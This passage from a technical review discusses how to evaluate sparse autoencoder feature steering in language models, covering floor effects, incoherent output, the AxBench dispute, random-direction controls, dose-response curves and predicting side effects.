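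Later layers can also compensate for an edit. If removing a feature directly lowers a token's logit by 2, and later layers then raise it by 1.5, the net effect is a drop of only 0.5. The experiments on stable regions showed that later layers can absorb small shifts, but those experiments didn't test removing features. A researcher could check for compensation by saving the later layers' outputs from a normal run and reusing them in the edited run. If the effect became larger, the later layers had been offsetting part of it.

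### Floor effects in GPT-2 Small

A test can't show that removing a feature harms a skill if the model doesn't have the skill. This is a floor effect, and small models are especially prone to it. It may be why Wybitul and Gilligan couldn't steer GPT-2 Small towards weddings.

*An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, an exploratory study on the forum LessWrong, ran into this problem with arithmetic. GPT-2 Small had answered every question wrongly in an earlier round, but Gemma 2 9B got all of these easy questions right, which left no errors to compare with its correct answers. The author added harder questions, such as logarithms and modular arithmetic, for a total of 88, each written in symbols and in two kinds of words.

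The table gives the results for features specific to mathematical text. Each of the 12 conditions pairs one way of writing the problems with one layer.

| Result | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature strength was correlated with accuracy | 2 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Removing the feature changed the output | 4 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

The post attributes GPT-2 Small's low count in the first row to a floor effect. Even those two correlations could be due to chance. Twelve independent tests at the usual 5 per cent level would produce two or more false positives about 12 per cent of the time.

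Accuracy alone can make it look as if GPT-2 Small hardly uses these features, because accuracy stays the same when removing a feature changes one wrong answer into another. A test for any change in the output detects those cases. On that test, the features had an effect in 4 conditions in GPT-2 Small and 2 in Gemma, a difference too small to show which model depends on them more.

The results also varied greatly between types of text. Removing a feature for German at layer 10 changed GPT-2 Small's most likely token on about 58 per cent of prompts, while removing features for formal English changed almost nothing at any layer. A researcher who tested only formal English could have concluded that removing features does nothing in this model.

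The absence of damage can be misleading too. Anthropic found that Claude 3 Sonnet's exam scores held up at moderate steering strengths, but Ronge and colleagues note that scores could also hold up if the features had little effect on the model.

### When the text becomes incoherent

If the unsteered model writes coherently with the same settings and the steered model consistently doesn't, the intervention has disturbed the model. The incoherence reveals little about what the feature means, because steering can cause it whether the feature's label is right or wrong.

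Suppose, with invented numbers, that each label has a 50 per cent chance of being right, and that changing a feature by a certain amount makes the text incoherent for 35 per cent of both correctly and wrongly labelled features. Seeing incoherent text then does not change the chance that a label is right. If the same change produces on-topic text for 40 per cent of correctly labelled features and only 5 per cent of wrongly labelled ones, seeing on-topic text raises that chance to 89 per cent.

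Word counts can make incoherence look like a meaningful effect. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen strengthened a Qwen feature labelled "metaphysical questions", the share of outputs containing philosophical vocabulary fell to 1.4 per cent at the highest strength. But 89 per cent of the outputs were loops or word salad, so philosophical words had disappeared along with most other sensible content. The drop therefore does not show that the feature suppresses philosophy.

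Incoherent text isn't evidence against a feature's label. Arad and colleagues' "hair" feature produced a fluent sentence about hair at one steering strength and endless repetition of "hair" at a higher one. When the output is incoherent, it makes sense to try lower strengths, but in a small model there may be no strength at which the concept appears and the text remains readable.

Incoherent text can still contain words that hint at what a feature represents. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen strengthened three Gemma features related to disclaimers and comparisons with humans, the model produced a recipe for "Humans-I-Can-Handle-Humans Tomato Soup". The repeated word fits the labels. But the feature for "primary" made the model repeat "school", so naming a feature after the word it repeats can be wrong. Magee's "I was so angry" is ambiguous in the same way, and would be better evidence for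 an anger direction if other vectors of the same length rarely produced it.

To test whether a model normally needs a feature to write grammatically, a researcher would have to remove the feature where it is normally active. Incoherent text produced by steering does not show this need, because steering also adds the feature's direction where the feature is usually inactive.

### Successes with GPT-2 models

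Steering with a sparse feature has worked well in at least one GPT-2 model. Earlier work had made GPT-2 XL's text angrier by subtracting its activations for "Calm" from those for "Anger" at layer 20, then adding the difference to prompts that began "I think you're". Other researchers later ran the word "Anger" through an SAE with 131,072 features. The strongest feature on the word's last token made up 16 per cent of that token's total feature strength. Both the passages that activated this feature and the tokens its direction favoured were about anger.

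For the same increase in loss, adding this one feature produced more angry continuations than adding the full difference between "Anger" and "Calm". This is good evidence for the label, because the feature meets both parts of Freiesleben's definition and the additional angry continuations did not come from doing more damage to the model.

When the same researchers kept only the SAE features they could interpret from a weddings vector, the resulting vector steered much worse than the original. Adding features from the opposite prompt, "I do not talk about weddings constantly", improved it considerably, but they couldn't explain why. GPT-2 XL also has 12 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small, so the anger result may not carry over.

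Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) tested SAEs on GPT-2 Small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". The SAEs captured interpretable features for this task, but those features were less effective for controlling the model than directions built from labelled examples. The test avoids two problems with free text. The answer is one word, so it can't drift into a loop, and GPT-2 Small can normally do the task, so there is no floor effect.

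### AxBench and its rebuttal

The main dispute is over larger models. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of steering Gemma 2 2B and 9B towards 500 concepts at each of two layers per model. The models responded to ordinary instructions, and a language model scored the responses from 0 to 2, using the method that Louapre later used for the Eiffel Tower. SAEs did badly, and prompting the model to include the concept worked best.

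Arad and colleagues repeated the SAE part of the test on Gemma 2 9B, with and without selecting features by output score. The table compares their results with AxBench's. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that trains a small number of additional weights.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| AxBench, prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| AxBench, LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| AxBench, difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
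| AxBench, SAE | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| AxBench, SAE feature chosen by activation | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Arad and colleagues, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Choosing the feature whose activation best detected the concept didn't improve AxBench's scores, which supports the distinction between input and output features. Arad and colleagues report that selecting features by output score makes SAE steering two to three times better. But at layer 31, their score was already 2.8 times AxBench's before selection, and selection raised it by only about a fifth. Other differences between the two set-ups must therefore explain most of the improvement at that layer. Selection also removes concepts whose features have low output scores, so the remaining concepts may be easier than the full set on which AxBench tested the other methods.

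Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that much of the problem lies in the labels. They ignored the existing descriptions and matched features in Gemma 2 9B with the topic tags that people had given posts on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. A feature that was active in posts tagged "baseball" but rarely in others would get the label "baseball". They kept the 50 best matches, also filtering by output score, and chose a separate steering strength for each.

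On topics from several forums, SAE steering scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA result but below prompting. Randomly chosen features with their existing labels scored about as poorly as AxBench had reported. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, so better labels seem to have mattered more than that score.

The comparison with LoRA isn't quite fair, because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench, which used different concepts. Prompting scored higher with the Stack Exchange labels than with AxBench's, probably because the Stack Exchange labels were simpler, and LoRA might have scored higher with them too. The results for the 50 best matches also can't show how well a typical feature steers.

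Still, the rebuttal makes poor steering weaker evidence of poor features. A feature can fail a test because its label is wrong or the steering strength is unsuitable, even if its direction has a clear and consistent effect. SAE steering came close to prompting on the concept score alone, so most of the remaining gap must come from fluency and instruction-following. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore describe feature steering as "controlled" damage. They consider it less useful than prompting for controlling a deployed model, but still useful for checking what a feature does.

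## Tests that separate a feature's effect from general damage

If steering always does a model some damage, researchers testing a feature have to find an effect that equal damage without the feature would not cause. Measuring the model's predictions on existing text is a better first step than examining generated text, which is also affected by chance, decoding settings and the model's own earlier mistakes.

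### The same text with and without the intervention

The researcher runs the model twice on each passage in a set, once normally and once with the intervention. The input text is the same in both runs, and each run produces a logit for every possible next token at every position.

The simplest comparison uses the logit difference between two tokens, a and b:

y(a) − y(b) = ln(p(a) / p(b)).

In the test sentence about Mary and John, a is "Mary" and b is "John". If several words fit the label, the researcher can add their probabilities to get p and use the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A rise of 1.2 in the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 3.3.

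KL divergence measures the change over the whole vocabulary. If p(z) is the normal probability of token z and q(z) its probability with the intervention, then

KL = Σ p(z) ln(p(z) / q(z)),

where the sum runs over all tokens. It has no upper limit. In the first section's example, raising the middle of three logits by 2 changed the probabilities from 72, 27 and 1 per cent to 27, 73 and 0.5 per cent. The KL divergence between the two is 0.46.

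KL divergence doesn't show which tokens changed, so it works best alongside the log-odds. If an intervention raises the probability of coffee words from 5 to 15 per cent and lowers the probabilities of all other tokens in proportion, the divergence is 0.05. A divergence of 0.5 would mean that most of the intervention's effect had nothing to do with coffee.

This method involves no sampling, so repeating it gives the same numbers apart from rounding. The model's own output never enters the context, so odd tokens can't influence later predictions. For the same reason, the method can't show whether the model would get stuck in a loop or recover from a mistake. It can also make serious damage look trivial. In an earlier example, a divergence of only 0.007 was enough to derail most 100-token texts.

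Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, measured the effects of steering over many tokens. They generated texts with a steered model, ran them back through the model and an SAE, and compared the average feature strengths with those for unsteered text. They did this for every feature of an SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 896 texts of 32 tokens each. One feature was active on months that followed a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with it mainly strengthened features for the digits of years, which usually come next. But the largest increase was in a feature that is active on 45 per cent of tokens and has no clear meaning, so this method doesn't fully explain an effect either.

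### Dose-response curves

A dose-response curve plots the effect at a series of strengths, and it should start with strengths that the feature reaches on ordinary text. For Louapre's Eiffel Tower feature, a quarter, half and all of the natural maximum would be about 1.2, 2.4 and 4.8. Louapre saw hardly any change in the text at strengths below 5, but the logits may already have been shifting.

At small enough strengths, the change in each logit should be proportional to α and the KL divergence to α², like the loss in the simplified model of steering. Subtracting the direction instead of adding it should reverse the sign of the logit changes. The slope measures the direction's effect on the model's predictions as long as this pattern holds. If the pattern fails at high strengths, later layers are responding differently, and the results there are weaker evidence of what the feature does at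 normal strengths.

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, such as talking like a pirate or deceiving the user, with coefficients from 1 to 20, and had GPT-4.1 grade the answers. As the coefficient increased, most traits became stronger and then weaker, while coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at large coefficients. The answers had therefore already lost some coherence and relevance at the coefficient where the trait was strongest.

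These curves start at too large a coefficient to show the effect of small changes. Bas and Novak used difference-of-means vectors, so a coefficient of 1 already moves an activation by the full difference between the two means.

### Random directions and unrelated features

The researcher repeats the whole curve with random directions at the same layer and token positions to show what any change of the same size would do. If the intervention's strength varies between tokens, the control's should vary in the same way. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) does this by giving a random direction the same magnitude at each position as the direction under study.

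The test needs several random directions, because any one of them might be unusual. If a feature were no different from 19 random directions, it would still have the largest effect of the 20 one time in 20. Nineteen is therefore the smallest number that can reach the usual 5 per cent significance level, and reaching 1 per cent takes 99.

The type of random direction also matters. Given Lee and Heimersheim's results in GPT-2 Small, an SAE direction will almost certainly increase KL divergence more than random vectors that are equally likely to point anywhere, so a larger increase is weak evidence about a feature's meaning. Random vectors that match the variation of real activations are a stricter control.

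Features with unrelated labels are another useful control because they show the effect of pushing along any learned direction. A coffee feature should raise the log-odds of coffee words more than equally large changes along features for tennis or legal citations do. If they all raise those log-odds by similar amounts, the effect isn't specific to the coffee feature.

### An invented example

Suppose a researcher uses prompts about drinks to test a feature labelled "coffee" in a small model. On these prompts, the model normally gives coffee words a total probability of 5 per cent (an invented figure).

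| Relative size | Coffee feature | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.1 | Log-odds of coffee words rise by 1.2; text intact | Log-odds rise by about 0.1; text intact |
| r = 1 | Word salad | Word salad |

At r = 0.1, the feature raises the probability of coffee words to 15 per cent, compared with 5.5 per cent for the random directions. This is good evidence that the feature's direction promotes coffee words, because changes of equal size along random directions barely do. The text is still coherent, so the extra coffee words aren't caused by general damage.

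The result doesn't show that the model relies on this feature when it writes about coffee without intervention. Only a removal experiment could test that. The label could also be too narrow. If features for tea and wine raised coffee words by 1.0, "drinks" might fit better.

At r = 1, the model fails whichever direction the researcher uses, so the failure is evidence about how large a change the model can tolerate at that layer, not about the coffee feature. A researcher who tested only that feature, and only at r = 1, might wrongly conclude that the model needs it for grammar.

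If the feature had broken the text at r = 0.4 and random directions had broken it only at r = 1, the feature's direction would be unusually disruptive. The feature still might not be important for grammar, since unrelated features might be just as disruptive.

### Losses on unrelated tasks

A model's text can stay coherent while the model gets worse at other things. The clearest example is in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, where researchers wanted Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, to refuse more harmful requests. They recorded which SAE features were active while it refused to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail, found one that increased refusals, fixed that feature's strength at 10 or 12, and added the SAE's reconstruction error back.

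The table shows refusals on Wild Guard (a set of safe and unsafe prompts) and accuracy on two tests unrelated to refusal.

| Feature strength | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not steered | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

Raising the strength from 10 to 12 increased the refusal rate on unsafe prompts by only 5 points, but lowered the MMLU score by 23 points and the GSM8K score by 34. Testing a single strength would not have shown how quickly the damage grows.

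The researchers found no refusals in the steered model's answers to these tests, so refusals didn't lower its scores. On MMLU, it chose option C far more often than any other. Always choosing C would score about 25 per cent, so part of the loss on MMLU may come from a preference for one letter rather than from lost knowledge. That preference can't explain the loss on GSM8K, where the model has to work out a number instead of choosing a letter.

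Repeating the experiment with a feature that made the model bring up Western philosophy sometimes lowered accuracy even more than the refusal feature did. In one answer, the model credited the computer scientist Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The losses are therefore not specific to refusal or safety. Repeating the experiment with random vectors of the same length could show whether they are specific to learned features.

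Similarly, steering a refusal feature in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct raised refusals of unsafe Wild Guard prompts from 60 to 80 per cent but lowered MMLU accuracy from 68 to 59 per cent.

Researchers could measure these losses only because the models scored well on the tests before steering. GPT-2 Small would probably fail almost all of GSM8K without steering, so a floor effect would hide any damage. A high starting score can also hide an effect. Phi-3 Mini already refused 90.5 per cent of another set of unsafe prompts, so steering could increase refusals only a little. Researchers should therefore check that the model's score is well above chance and well below the maximum before any intervention.

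### Measures of coherence

No single measure detects every kind of incoherent text, as the table shows.

| Measure | What it detects well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity under the unsteered model | Word salad | Loops |
| Repetition rate | Loops | Word salad, repetition with small changes |
| Score from a judging model | Ungrammatical or disconnected text | Repetition across separate answers |
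| Accuracy on a test | Lost knowledge or reasoning | Incoherence that appears only in long answers |

Repetitive text can have low perplexity because a loop is easy to predict, as in the greedy passages from Holtzman and colleagues. Averaging can hide both repetition and incoherence. If half of a text's tokens form a loop with a perplexity of 1.5 and the other half are word salad with a perplexity of 100, the whole text has a perplexity of about 12, almost the same as the human writing in that study. Researchers should therefore treat unusually low values as a warning too, and check separate stretches of text.

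In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) used all four kinds of measure. They instructed Llama 3.3 70B to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered it back towards honesty or compassion. One of their three methods added the same vector to every token's activations. The other two changed only activations that fell on the wrong side of a boundary.

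With honesty steering, uniform addition gave single answers a judged coherence of 89 out of 100, compared with 95 for the unsteered model with honest instructions. Accuracy and answer quality also fell on all three benchmarks. In five-turn conversations, all three methods kept coherence close to that of the honest model, but uniform addition produced the most repetition, since a reply can be fluent by itself and still reuse sentences from earlier replies.

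Answer length was another sign of damage. When the researchers steered strongly towards compassion with uniform addition, the average answer grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000, close to the limit of 1,024. But they calculated cross-entropy (the logarithm of perplexity) from only the first 50 tokens, so it would miss any problem that began later.

A judging model can also give high scores for something other than coherence. Chalnev and colleagues may have had this problem when they tested SAE-targeted steering. The method looks for a vector that strengthens the chosen feature in the text the model writes while changing little else, and adds that vector instead of the feature's decoder direction. To find the vector, they measured the effects of 50,000 vectors and fitted a linear formula that predicts the effect of a new one. The formula has a constant part that is the same for every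 vector, and the final steering vector includes a component meant to counteract it.

The researchers sampled 256 texts of 32 tokens from Gemma 2 2B, using the prompt "I think". GPT-4o mini graded the texts' coherence and how well they covered a chosen topic, and the researchers rescaled the grades to between 0 and 1. Coherence was only 0.64 without steering. With targeted steering, it rose to about 0.71 before falling at higher strengths, although the method wasn't designed to improve the model's writing.

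Chalnev and colleagues steered with the counteracting component alone and compared it with random vectors. Coherence rose to 0.72 and then fell rapidly with the component, whereas with random vectors it stayed flat at first and then gradually fell. So not just any mild disturbance would cause the rise.

The component also seemed to make proper nouns more common. At a high strength, almost every text contained one. GPT-4o mini may have given higher grades to texts with names in them. Or the component may suppress features typical of incoherent text, which would be a real improvement. It was unclear which explanation was right. Replacing the names with ordinary nouns and grading the texts again would help separate these explanations.

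This problem probably doesn't overturn their main result. They multiplied the grades for topic and coherence, and the average best score was 0.36 for targeted steering, 0.22 for difference-of-means vectors and 0.13 for SAE decoder directions. The rise from 0.64 to 0.71 is 11 per cent, far too small to explain those gaps. But a researcher who looked only at the coherence score might have concluded that steering made the model write better.

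Excluding answers can also bias a judge's scores. Bas and Novak treated an answer as missing if GPT-4.1 didn't give a clear enough numerical grade. If gibberish is harder to grade than ordinary text, leaving those answers out would make steering look less harmful. Reporting the number of missing grades at each steering strength would show whether this happened.

### How many samples are enough

Suppose 14 of 20 steered texts are on topic, compared with 10 of 20 texts with a random direction. The difference is 20 percentage points. With n texts in each group and success rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate 95 per cent margin of error is

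1.96 √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n).

For rates of 0.7 and 0.5 with 20 texts per group, the margin of error is about 30 points. The true difference could be anywhere from about −10 to +50 points, so steering may not raise the on-topic rate. At the same rates, about 45 texts per group would reduce the margin to 20 points, and about 177 would reduce it to 10. Chalnev and colleagues used 256, which would give a margin of about 8 points.

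The formula assumes that the texts are independent samples of the cases the researcher wants to study. If all 20 come from one prompt, the margin applies only to that prompt, so generating one text from each of 20 prompts usually reveals more about a feature. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) cites earlier work in which difference-of-means vectors shifted behaviour in the wrong direction on 30 to 50 per cent of inputs. An average can hide such reversals, so researchers should use many prompts and report how the effect varies between them.

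### Predicting side effects before steering

Running all these controls on thousands of features would take a lot of compute. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tested whether simple statistics can identify features likely to have clean effects. Duan studied 300 features in each of four models, taking all measurements on fixed 48-token passages from Wikipedia. For each feature, Duan added the decoder direction with α = 1 at the last token and recorded two properties.

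The first is how consistent the effect is. If Δᵢ is the change in all the logits for passage i, and Δ̄ is the average change over all passages, consistency is the average of

cos(Δᵢ, Δ̄).

The first property is how consistently the feature shifts the logits. This score is 1 if the shift is always in the same direction, and lower if the direction depends on the passage. The second is how far the effect spreads, measured as the number of features in a later layer whose strength changes by more than a small threshold.

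Duan then tried to predict both properties from statistics that don't require steering. These include how closely a feature's decoder direction resembles those of its nearest neighbours (crowding), which other features are active at the same time, and how strongly the direction would affect the logits if it bypassed the later layers. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured values for features not used to fit the formula.

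| Model | Consistency | Spread | Best single predictor of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.55 | 0.56 | Crowding |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | Direct effect on the logits |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | Length of the encoder vector |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | Direct effect on the logits |

A correlation of 0.55 means the formula would put about two out of three pairs of features in the right order, assuming the values are close to normally distributed. The formula is a better predictor than how often or how strongly a feature is active, but it isn't reliable enough to replace a test. In GPT-2 Small, features in crowded parts of the SAE disturbed more of the later features, as we would expect if overlap between directions causes side effects.

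Duan also used the formula to choose 25 to 32 features predicted to be clean and an equal number predicted to be messy, then steered with both groups on new passages. In GPT-2 Small, the clean features had more consistent effects (0.61 against 0.54, ignoring the sign of the effect) and less spread relative to the size of their effect. In Pythia-70M, the clean features did better only on consistency, and in Llama only on spread. Gemma's clean features had slightly less spread, but their effects were no more consistent. The result for spread in GPT-2 Small was not significant under the strictest correction for multiple tests, and it weakened when Duan doubled α.

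Consistency was above 0.5 for both groups in GPT-2 Small and above 0.8 in Pythia-70M, but only around 0.2 in Gemma and Llama. One likely reason is that Duan steered much closer to the output in the first two models. Only four layers remained in GPT-2 Small and one in Pythia-70M, compared with 13 in Gemma and 15 in Llama, and each remaining layer can respond differently to different passages. The SAEs also differed in type, so we can't conclude from these numbers that features in small models are more consistent.

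Duan generated no text and made only small changes. For a direction of length 1, α = 1 gives a change about 6 per cent as long as a typical activation at that layer of Llama. The study therefore can't show whether features with clean effects at this strength would also leave the text coherent at higher strengths.

Success in generated text may be harder to predict. Bas and Novak found no relation across 50 behaviours between how well steering worked and how far apart the positive and negative examples were (a correlation of −0.05). Agreement between examples may be a better predictor. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering worked better when the differences between the positive and negative example in each pair pointed in similar directions. When the directions varied more, the differences partly cancelled out in the average, which left a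 shorter steering vector. A decoder direction isn't an average of examples, so this check doesn't apply to it directly, but Duan's measure of consistency is a similar check on the feature's effects.
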